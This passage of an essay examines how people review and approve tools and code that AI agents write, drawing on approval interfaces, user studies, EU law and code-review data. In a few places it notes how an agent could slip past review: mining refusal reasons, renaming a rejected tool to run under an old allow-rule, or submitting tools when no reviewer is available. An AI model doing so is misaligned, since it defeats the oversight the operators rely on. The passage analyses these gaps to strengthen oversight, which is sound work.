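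A limit on refusals helps when an agent keeps trying. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code hands over to a person after three in a row, or 20 in a session. These limits matter more when refusals come with detailed reasons, because an agent could also use the reasons to work out what would get past the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for this.

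Some requests should always be rejected. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 56.1% would never give it administrator rights on a computer, and 23.4% would never let it delete anything. One interviewee preferred to carry out any justified deletion personally. An operator can write such refusals down in advance, so the agent doesn't have to ask and nobody can approve the request by accident. Claude Code does this for sending code or secrets to outside parties. Its automated reviewer should never approve such an action, so a user who wants it must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

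### What current interfaces let a reviewer do

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI models, has the longest list of decisions. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* lists five possible responses to a call: approve, modify, reject, escalate (pass it to the next reviewer in a chain) or terminate (end the current test). Inspect's built-in human approver cannot offer "modify" because the person at the screen has no way to enter a changed call. Developers can write their own approver to modify calls, which could be a program, a model or a custom screen for a person.

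| System | What a person can answer | What a modification can change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, built-in screen | Approve, reject, terminate | Nothing |
| Inspect, custom component | Any of the five answers | The inputs of the call |
| OpenAI's agent kit | Approve or reject, once or for the rest of the run | Nothing |
| LangChain | Approve, edit, reject, respond | The inputs and which tool runs |

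The systems differ in how far a modification may go. If a modified call in Inspect names a different tool, the test fails with an error. LangChain allows the swap, according to its *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*. This helps when the agent has picked the wrong tool, but the reviewer then needs to know what the replacement does. Inspect logs both the original call and the modified one, so anyone reading the log can see what the reviewer changed.

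None of these systems treats a change to a tool's code as a separate kind of decision. An agent often creates a tool by calling another tool that writes a file, and the new code is an input to that call. If a LangChain reviewer edits the code, the software handles it like any other edited input and does not send the result back for testing. With OpenAI's kit, a reviewer who wanted a change would reject the call and request the change in the message to the model.

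LangChain's fourth answer, "respond", lets a person answer a question from the agent, and the reply is used as the tool's output. LangChain warns against using it to refuse a tool call. If the shop's owner typed "No, leave the orders alone" as a response, the model would receive this as the result of a successful call.

Inspect's documentation also describes a gap that affects AI-generated tools. In one mode of Codex, the model writes a script that calls other tools. Inspect's rules cover the command that starts the script but not the calls the script makes, so a person who approves the command in effect approves all of those calls.

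### When nobody answers

A reviewer might not answer a request because they are asleep, on holiday or no longer at the company. The system can then wait, send the request to someone else or apply a default.

An agent can safely wait for an answer if its paused work is saved. LangChain keeps a tool call pending until someone answers, and OpenAI's kit can save the whole run and resume it days later. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an agent whose terminal version blocks until the user answers, while its web version checks periodically for an answer.

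A reviewer may answer after the situation has changed. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run so that it resumes with the matching code. According to LangChain, if a condition triggered the review, the software checks that condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer holds, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. For a new tool, the system should confirm that the code and data still match the trial run and ask the reviewer again if they don't.

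AWS recommends time limits on requests, after which a request goes to a second reviewer or a safe default applies. Its companion guidance on changes to agents, *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, suggests approving low-risk changes automatically when nobody responds and sending riskier ones to a backup reviewer. Automatic approval is unsuitable for an escalated tool, which reached a person only because it exceeded the permitted risk. It would also let an agent get any tool approved by submitting it when no reviewer was available.

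Several systems refuse by default when they cannot get an answer from a person. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, blocks a command if it needs an answer and cannot reach a screen to ask on, according to its *Exec approvals* documentation. For security testing, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to block the action if the review times out. Claude Code ends the process if it reaches its limit on refusals and has no person to ask.

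The agent should still be able to tell a missing response from a refusal. Codex reports timeouts separately, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. An agent that mistook a timeout for a refusal might abandon a good tool, or write a worse one to avoid the supposed objection.

### When to ask a second person

Some actions should have at least two reviewers. Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents (2026) includes approval by a quorum, or minimum number of people. AWS advises that several people, including a technical lead and a business owner, approve any change that gives an agent a new category of tool. This advice concerns changes that staff make, but a tool the agent writes for itself can expand what the agent can do just as much.

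A second reviewer is more useful when the possible loss is larger. People using the ledger in the experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues refused 75.8% of unsafe requests and 14.2% of harmless ones. If two such reviewers erred independently and either could refuse a tool, they would stop 94.1% of harmful tools and 26.4% of harmless ones. For a tool with a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the second review would reduce the expected loss by another $183, slightly less than the $200 it costs. If the possible loss were $1 million, the reduction would be about $1,830.

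A second reviewer therefore makes the most sense for irreversible actions, since nobody can reduce the loss afterwards. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest extra confirmation for requests whose consequences are hard to undo. But two people who read the same package tend to miss the same things, so it would help to give them different jobs. For example, the shop's owner could judge the consequences while a developer checks the permissions and the failed-upload case.

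### All three decisions for `archive_old_orders`

If the owner approves version 1 unchanged, even for only one run, the shop loses the refund records unless someone restores them from a backup within 14 days. If the approval covers the library and has no end date, the tool also deletes the refund records of every order that later passes the cutoff.

The owner rejects it instead and gives a reason the agent can use: "This deletes refund records, which I asked you to keep. Do not delete orders or refunds by any other means. Try a database index first and measure the page." The system does not give the agent or its tools permission to delete. Adding an index also changes the database, so the agent has to ask again, but this change is small and easy to undo. If the index makes the page fast enough, the shop does not need the tool.

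Suppose the index helps too little. The owner then modifies the tool's permissions, replacing the administrator's account with one that can only read orders and call the database procedure described earlier, which does not delete recent orders or any with a refund. Version 1 deletes orders directly, so under the new account it would upload the old orders each night, stop with an error when it tried to delete them, and upload them again the next night. The agent therefore writes version 2, which calls the procedure, and the system treats it as a new tool.

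The second trial run deletes 45,104 orders and no refund records. The 3,106 orders that have a refund stay in the shop. In another trial, the upload fails halfway and nothing is deleted. A small test upload to the real storage service works. The first full run is much larger than any later one, so the owner asks the developer who looks after the database to approve it as well. These figures are also invented.

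| Part of the approval | First run | Nightly runs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Version 2, identified by its fingerprint | The same |
| Scope | Once, tonight at 02:00 | Every night at 02:00 |
| Cutoff | Two years | Two years |
| Most orders it may delete | 45,104 | 100 |
| Refund records it may delete | None | None |
| Approved by | The owner and the developer | The owner |
| Ends | After the run | After 30 days, or when the code, permissions or database structure changes |
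| If nobody renews it | – | The tool stops running |

If the owner forgets to renew the approval, about 19 more old orders stay in the live database each day. The page might slow down a little over the following months, but the owner can approve the tool again at any time.

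## What makes an approval meaningful

The approval of version 2 of `archive_old_orders` includes two names, strict limits and an end date, but these don't show whether the owner would have refused the tool if the second trial run had deleted refund records again. If the owner would have approved it anyway, the approval created a record without protecting the shop.

### A definition that an operator can check

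Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an eye on AI* that ideas of human oversight "lack a common foundational understanding". For AI-generated tools, it helps to choose a definition that an operator can test: an approval is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, skill, time and authority to refuse, and would refuse a harmful tool more often than a harmless one.

| Condition | How an operator could check it | How it could fail for `archive_old_orders` |
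|---|---|---|
| Information | Ask the reviewer what the tool would change | The package leaves out the refund records |
| Skill | Ask the reviewer to explain a known fault in an earlier tool | The owner cannot tell what the code does after a failed upload |
| Time | Compare decision times with the time it takes to read the package | The owner approves after four seconds |
| Authority | Look up what happened after past refusals | A manager overturns every refusal |
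| Better than chance | Plant harmful and harmless tools and compare the refusals | The owner refuses both kinds equally often |

The shop's protection depends on which tools reviewers refuse, but an operator who tested only that would not know what to fix when a reviewer failed. A reviewer who approves a tool that deletes refunds may have missed the deletion, or may have seen it and expected the manager to overrule a refusal. A better review package would solve only the first problem.

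In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy, law and psychology to reach similar conditions. They assume the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can do that reliably only if they have an action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know about the harm and the action (epistemic access), can choose the action and carry it out (self-control), and want to avert the harm (fitting intentions).

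A button alone does not give a reviewer causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. "Deny" is a pseudo-option if the agent can save the rejected tool under a new name and run it under an old allow-rule. The reviewer also needs self-control, which includes the ability to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

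The definition used here has no separate condition for the reviewer's intentions, because an operator cannot observe them. A reviewer who is paid for each approval may let harmful tools through despite having plenty of information and time. Planting harmful tools among the submissions would expose this, whatever the reviewer's motives.

A formal sign-off shows that an authorised person approved the tool, and a signed fingerprint also shows exactly which code they approved. Neither shows that the person read the code before signing.

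Accountability determines whom to ask, or blame, after something goes wrong. It may make a reviewer more careful, but an organisation can also hold someone accountable who had no real chance to prevent the harm. Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility depends on causal power, knowledge and self-control. Under their view, an owner whose package left out the refund records would not be morally responsible for losing them, even if their name was in the log. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 46% of the developers surveyed feared being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

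### Two reviewers who test the definition

Whether a reviewer's approvals are meaningful depends on what the reviewer would do with a harmful tool, and nobody can know that until the reviewer is shown one. If every tool submitted in a year is safe, a reviewer who approves them all after careful reading will have the same record of correct decisions as one who approves them all without opening a package.

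A reviewer who refused one tool in five at random would stop about 20% of the harm, which is more than the people in Anthropic's experiment below stopped. But the reviewer would also refuse 20% of the harmless tools, so their approvals would not be meaningful.

This reviewer is never worth paying for, either. If the reviewer refuses a share q of all tools regardless of what they do, and the other letters mean the same as in the earlier formula, the net gain from each review is

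q × (p × L − (1 − p) × B) − c.

The part in brackets, the expected loss minus the expected benefit, is what the operator would gain by blocking the tool without review. If it is positive, the operator gains more by blocking every tool than by blocking a random fifth of them. If it is negative, the operator does best by allowing every tool. Either way, the operator does better without the reviewer and saves the cost of the review.

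The definition is easy to meet. A reviewer who refuses 14% of harmful tools and 13% of harmless ones barely meets it, but such a small difference would rarely justify the reviews. An operator still has to put both rates into the earlier formula to find out whether a meaningful approval is also worthwhile.

### What European law requires

The best-known legal standard is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, for example in education, asylum or criminal proceedings. An agent that writes tools for screening job applicants might be covered, but one that maintains a web shop's database almost certainly would not be.

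Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, EU lawmakers amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA explains that this date covers stand-alone high-risk systems, and that systems built into products have until 2 August 2028.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These requirements cover information and authority, and some of what reviewers need to use their skill. The article does not mention time for review or explicitly require anyone to test whether reviewers catch harmful outputs.

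Article 14 also requires that reviewers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object, among other things, that this duty falls on the provider, who builds the system. Heavy workloads and poor working conditions also cause automation bias, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls those. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that this includes making them aware of automation bias.

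Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will only notify reviewers that the bias exists, for example with a line on the approval screen such as "People tend to trust AI too much." They argue that this is not enough, because the article requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing does not make oversight effective.

Enforcing the rule would be hard. One bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer was biased, since careful people also make mistakes. A court would need to examine many decisions and know which ones were right. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness standard of 80%, but the employer could still judge the selection fair. The right decision is often clearer for a tool. If the owner asked to keep the refund history and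 the trial run deleted part of it, the reviewer should have rejected the tool.

A rule against trusting machines too much can lead people to trust them too little. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers could comply by encouraging reviewers to reject good outputs, which would harm everyone who needed them. The definition of a meaningful approval discourages this because it also counts refusals of harmless tools as errors.

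A similar problem arises in European data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might be tempted to avoid the restriction by adding a person who agrees with everything. The EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), describes effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", such as preventing harm. By that standard, a reviewer would almost have to refuse something harmful to count as effective. But a careful reviewer may have no measurable impact in a year when every tool is safe, so an operator would still need to find out what that reviewer would do with a harmful one.

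### When an approval step makes a system less safe

A weak approval step can be worse than none if it leads people to accept a system they would otherwise have restricted. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this argument about the algorithms that courts, police and welfare offices use. Green examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or passed laws, and concluded that most research contradicts their assumption that people can reliably provide the oversight expected of them. The policies create a false sense of security, and they let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a bad algorithm onto the junior official who was supposed to check it.

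Something similar could happen in the web shop. Its owner might give an agent's tool an administrator's account only because a person checks every tool first. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful tools, the shop is in much more danger than it was with a read-only account and no reviewer.

Green's argument is stronger when review replaces other limits than when it is added to them. If the tool can only call a database procedure that rejects refund deletions, a weak reviewer wastes some time but doesn't put the refunds at risk. Sterz and colleagues are also less pessimistic than Green about the evidence. They call it mixed and cite cases in which human operators found errors made by automated systems.

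Green proposes keeping human oversight, but requiring an agency to first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency would then submit this justification to public review before adopting the algorithm. A web shop does not need public review, but its owner should still find out how well the reviewer does before giving any tool a dangerous permission.

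### Why an approval rate proves little

Operators usually know how often their reviewers approve. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate isn't necessarily alarming, because very different reviewers could produce it. Suppose two people each review the same 1,000 tools, ten of them harmful, and each rejects 30. Both approve 97%, even if one rejects all ten harmful tools and the other approves them all.

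| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tools refused | 10 of 10 | 0.3 of 10, on average |
| Harmless tools refused | 20 of 990 | 29.7 of 990, on average |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Most tools are harmless, so the approval rate almost entirely reflects decisions about harmless tools. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which tools were harmful, and in ordinary work nobody labels them. An operator can solve this by planting tools whose effects it already knows.

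For the web shop, a planted tool could be a copy of `archive_old_orders` that also deletes refund records, with a real effects report from a trial run. The system must block the tool from running even if the reviewer approves it. The operator should also plant harmless tools that look similar, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

A few planted tools are enough to tell whether a reviewer is guessing, but not to measure their detection rate well. A reviewer who refuses 15 of 20 harmful tools and 3 of 20 harmless ones is almost certainly not guessing, but their true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Planted tools also test only the kinds of harm that someone thought to include, so a good score is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch other kinds of attack.

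### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of this kind for coding agents. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

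Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is between roughly 12% and 16%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The people refused only 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that the automated reviewer stopped alone. The earlier calculation for two reviewers assumed that their errors are independent, and these results are a reason not to rely on that assumption.

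Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could differences between testers. Anthropic does not report randomizing when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them.

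Anthropic does not report how often the testers, or auto mode, refused harmless commands in the study. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, their 13.6% refusal rate for harmful commands was better than chance, and their approvals were meaningful in a weak sense. By the end of a long session, that rate was 5%, hardly different from 3%.

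The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Some may have reasoned that a test environment contains nothing worth protecting, in which case approving was not careless. People with a real customer database might refuse more often. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful. Anthropic had an interest in this result, as it did in its figures on allow-rules, so an independent replication would be valuable.

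The result is harder to interpret for whole tools. A clearly dangerous command is about a line long, and anyone who reads it can see the danger. The danger in `archive_old_orders` was not visible even in its code, so a reviewer who saw only the code could do worse. But a person who gets one escalated tool a day may read it more closely than they would the sixtieth command of an afternoon.

Another of Anthropic's figures supports this. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they do not agree to everything an agent proposes. A plan comes at a natural break in the work, and the user has to judge its goal, which they probably know well. The 39% does not measure how often people detect harm, because they reject plans when they prefer another approach or want a change, and few of those plans would have done any harm. An escalated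 tool with a good package has more in common with a plan than with a command, but nobody has measured how often people refuse harmful tools.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action. Among those who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

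The 61% figure represents 64 of 105 developers, compared with 67% among those who reviewed less of the code carefully. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the researchers could infer almost nothing about developers' care with actions from their care with code.

One habit did go with closer review. Developers who inspected diffs less often waved through four of the seven types of action:

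- reading passwords and other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or regulated data
- changing production systems, including databases
- running destructive or privileged commands

The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This fits the results for effects reports and consequence statements, but developers who inspect diffs may already be more careful.

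Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more. This is discouraging for the approach in Article 14, which relies partly on making people aware of a bias.

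Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without looking, and they did not compensate with other safeguards. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types.

The survey relies on self-reported answers and cannot show that any of these approvals led to harm. Approving a familiar, harmless action without a close look can also be sensible. Still, the results show that an organisation should not assume it has solved the problem by appointing its best code reviewer to approve tools.

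### Why people stop noticing

People did far better in the interface study by Hossain and colleagues than in Anthropic's experiment. Results fell between the two in Ting Yan's study of everyday tasks, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). People outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people approved or refused each action.

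| Study | Share of requests that people should refuse | Detection rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 59.7% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |

A better display explains at most part of the gap. Even with a conventional prompt, people in the interface study refused 45% of unsafe requests. Those requests were also harder to judge than Anthropic's, because the danger often came from something the agent had done several steps earlier.

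The task is the more likely explanation. Participants in the interface study spent about 20 minutes only judging requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were trying to code, and the prompts that interrupted them were nearly all harmless. A person who reviews AI-generated tools between other jobs is in a situation much more like the testers'.

#### Too many requests

Approval fatigue explains part of this, and people seem to underestimate it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. These answers are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% detection rate among Anthropic's testers, although the two groups were different people. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything.

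Sending fewer requests may not be enough to restore attention. In another of Yan's groups, an automated reviewer handled eight of the harmless actions, so people decided on only ten. They still approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, versus 40.3% in the group that decided on all 18. A session of 18 actions is too short to tire people much, so this does not contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions. But it suggests that people also approve unwanted actions for other reasons, such as finding them useful. Of those asked about every action, 88.2% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had requested the call.

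People in a third group set their own rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 81% of these rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task. Yet all three groups reported a similarly high feeling of control. A reviewer who feels in control may therefore offer very little protection, and operators should not treat that feeling as evidence that approvals are meaningful.

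Better packages can also be more tiring. People who used the ledger rated their workload at 43.0 on a standard scale from 0 to 100, compared with 27.3 for the conventional prompt. Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on only 12 requests per person, so it is unknown whether it would keep its advantage by the fiftieth request.

#### Rare targets

People are also more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a target object. They missed about 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did. When targets were rare, the volunteers learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and gave up searching sooner.

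Judging a tool differs from searching a picture, so the effect may not be the same size. But the cause is present in both tasks. If one tool in 100 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and finishes early. A detection rate measured on tests where half the tools are harmful therefore probably overstates the share of harmful tools that reviewers catch in ordinary work.

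Better agents could make this worse. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, several practitioners said they watched their agent less closely after it had done well a few times, and 31.8% of those surveyed reported the same.

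#### Trust in the machine

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a bad tool because the package contains a reassuring verdict, even when the reviewer is rested and bad tools are common. Researchers documented the bias in aviation long before language models existed. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that psychologists mainly treat it as a problem of attention, in which people use the machine's output instead of looking for themselves. Training, workload, task complexity and screen design can all affect it.

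The right remedy depends on the cause. If reviewers are tired, a shorter queue or a break may help. If they hardly ever see a harmful tool, planting some in the queue gives them practice. Neither remedy would do much for a reviewer who believes the words "all six tests passed", which is another reason to leave verdicts out of the package.

### Why most refusals will be wrong

Most of the tools that even a good reviewer refuses will be harmless, because harmless tools are so much more common. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tools are harmful, and the reviewer does as well as people using the ledger, who detected 75.8% of harmful tools and wrongly refused 14.2% of harmless ones. The reviewer would then refuse about 8 harmful tools and 141 harmless ones.

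| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tools | 7.6 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Harmless tools | 140.6 | 849.4 | 990 |
| All tools | 148.2 | 851.8 | 1,000 |

Only about 8 of the 148 refusals, or one in twenty, are correct, but the review still reduces the share of approved tools that are harmful from 1% to about 0.3%. If a harmful tool costs $100,000 and a review costs $200, as in the earlier example, reviewing all 1,000 tools pays for itself as long as a harmless tool is worth less than about $4,000.

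The share of refusals that are right does not show how good a reviewer is. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful tools and refuses 3% of harmless ones, roughly what Anthropic's figures suggest for permission prompts, would refuse about 31 of the 1,000 tools. Of those refusals, 1.4 would be right, which is also about one in twenty, but this reviewer would let 8.6 harmful tools through instead of 2.4.

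False alarms can also weaken the reviewer's authority. Colleagues waiting for their tools will notice that 19 of 20 refusals were unnecessary, and a manager may start to overrule the reviewer. The reviewer may notice too, and refuse less often. Either response can lower a detection rate that was good at the start, even if the reviewer never tires.

A good trigger reduces the problem by sending people fewer harmless tools. If 10% of the tools that reach the reviewer are harmful, instead of 1%, 37% of the same person's refusals are correct. The benefit may be larger, because the reviewer would see harmful tools more often.

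It also helps to treat a refusal as a reason to examine the tool more closely rather than as a final decision. Suppose a developer examines the 148 refused tools, clears nine in ten of the harmless ones and keeps all the harmful ones blocked. About 22 tools would remain blocked, roughly a third of them harmful. The developer would study 148 tools closely instead of 1,000.

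## Can people judge code that arrives faster than they can read it?

If each of the 148 refused tools were as long as `archive_old_orders`, the developer would have about 22,000 lines of code to study. In one project from May 2026, AI agents at their fastest wrote that much in 17 minutes. Differences of this size are behind a common argument against human approval of AI-written code:

1. A meaningful approval requires understanding the code.
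2. People can understand code only by reading it, and they read at a limited speed.
3. Agents write code faster than that.
4. So human approval of AI-written code is not meaningful at scale.

There is good evidence that people read code slowly and that agents write it quickly. The rest of the argument is weaker, because a person may be able to judge what a tool does to their data without understanding its code, and because people have to approve only a small part of what agents write if the system has a good trigger.

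### How fast people can read code

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) traces code review from the formal inspections of the 1970s, in which a group went through a program line by line, to the quick online reviews that most companies use today.

The usual speed limits come from research on people reviewing other people's code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites studies that advise reading no more than 200 lines an hour. Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, gives a limit of 400 and adds that reviewers achieve little after the first hour. Depierre is a sceptic of AI coding tools and does not name the studies behind these figures, but 400 is not unfairly low, since the other source recommends half that speed. At 400 lines an hour, `archive_old_orders` takes 22.5 minutes to read.

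Few people can read this carefully all day. Depierre found no research on how long a reviewer needs to recover, but guesses that most people can manage about two one-hour sessions a day. In that time they could review 800 lines, or five tools the size of `archive_old_orders`.

These limits may be too generous for AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when an AI had written the code. Reviewers may also lose practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at reading and debugging code than those who did not.

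But AI can also help people read code. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the time they spent reviewing each line by 40%. If the same saving applied to careful reading, it would raise the ceiling from 400 lines an hour to about 670. That gain is useful but small compared with the growth in the amount of code, and the 40% figure doesn't cover how many defects the engineers found.

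### What readers catch

Reviewers can miss serious flaws even when they have time to read the code, and they did so long before agents wrote much of it. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 security defects that had passed review in Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops. In two other large projects, OpenStack and Qt, reviewers seldom discussed security. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) used a keyword search to select 20,995 review comments from these projects, and only 614 were about security.

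Neither study gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained. *Less is More* (2022) avoided this problem by planting two vulnerabilities in code that about 150 developers then reviewed.

| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the first flaw | Found the second flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 3% | 21% |
| Review the code with a focus on security | about 46% | about 62% |

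One developer who had no security instructions said they had been thinking about structure and readability rather than security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes a similar experiment, in which several developers missed a well-known and easily detected vulnerability. When the researchers told other developers that the code contained a vulnerability, many found it.

These results predate coding agents, but they weaken the idea that reading every line was once a reliable safeguard. Reviewers were far more likely to find security problems when they knew to look for them, but even then they often missed them. An escalation package that names the rule a tool broke gives the reviewer a similar hint.

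There is less evidence on how many flaws people catch in AI-written code. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect in only 39% of cases, although the programs were far smaller than most tools. Anthropic's engineers also missed the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, claude.ai. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs.

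Often nobody seems to review the code that agents write. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. About 61% had no recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed 23%, and only 16% showed any sign that a person had taken part. Some people may have read the code without leaving a record. But *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of 1,000 leading open-source projects, found that defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files when review was shallow.

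### How fast agents write it

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Line counts are still a reasonable measure of a reviewer's workload, because the reviewer has to read the unproductive lines too. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with Claude.

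*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company where output grew quickly. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
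| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, but people were probably not reading twice as many changes, each nearly twice as long, as carefully as before.

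Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in open-source projects from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers left 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure was 46% for pull requests with no detectable AI use, though some of these probably involved AI too. More verbose code could explain part of the fall, because it would spread the same number of comments over more lines.

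The best evidence against the sceptics also comes from He and colleagues. Although people reviewed a smaller share of the code and commented less, the company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and fixes after merging stayed level. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little, or the automated reviewers replaced it well. But these measures are coarse, because a company undoes a change when someone notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

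### One engineer and a million lines

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. He was the only engineer and supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once, which together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. Keeping up with that peak rate would take 195 people each reading 400 lines an hour. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released.

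Reading 535,496 lines at 400 an hour takes about 1,340 hours, which would occupy 15 people for eight hours a day over the 11 days. The change that Sumner finally merged was larger, adding 1,009,272 lines. The table gives the number of people needed on the same schedule.

| Lines to read | At 200 lines an hour | At 400 lines an hour | At 670 lines an hour, with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 535,496 (the original program) | 30 people | 15 people | 9 people |
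| 1,009,272 (the merged change) | 57 people | 29 people | 17 people |

If people can read carefully for only two hours a day, even the original program would need 61 of them.

Sumner did read "a lot of the code", comparing the old and new versions side by side, but he could not have read all of it. He relied mainly on the following:

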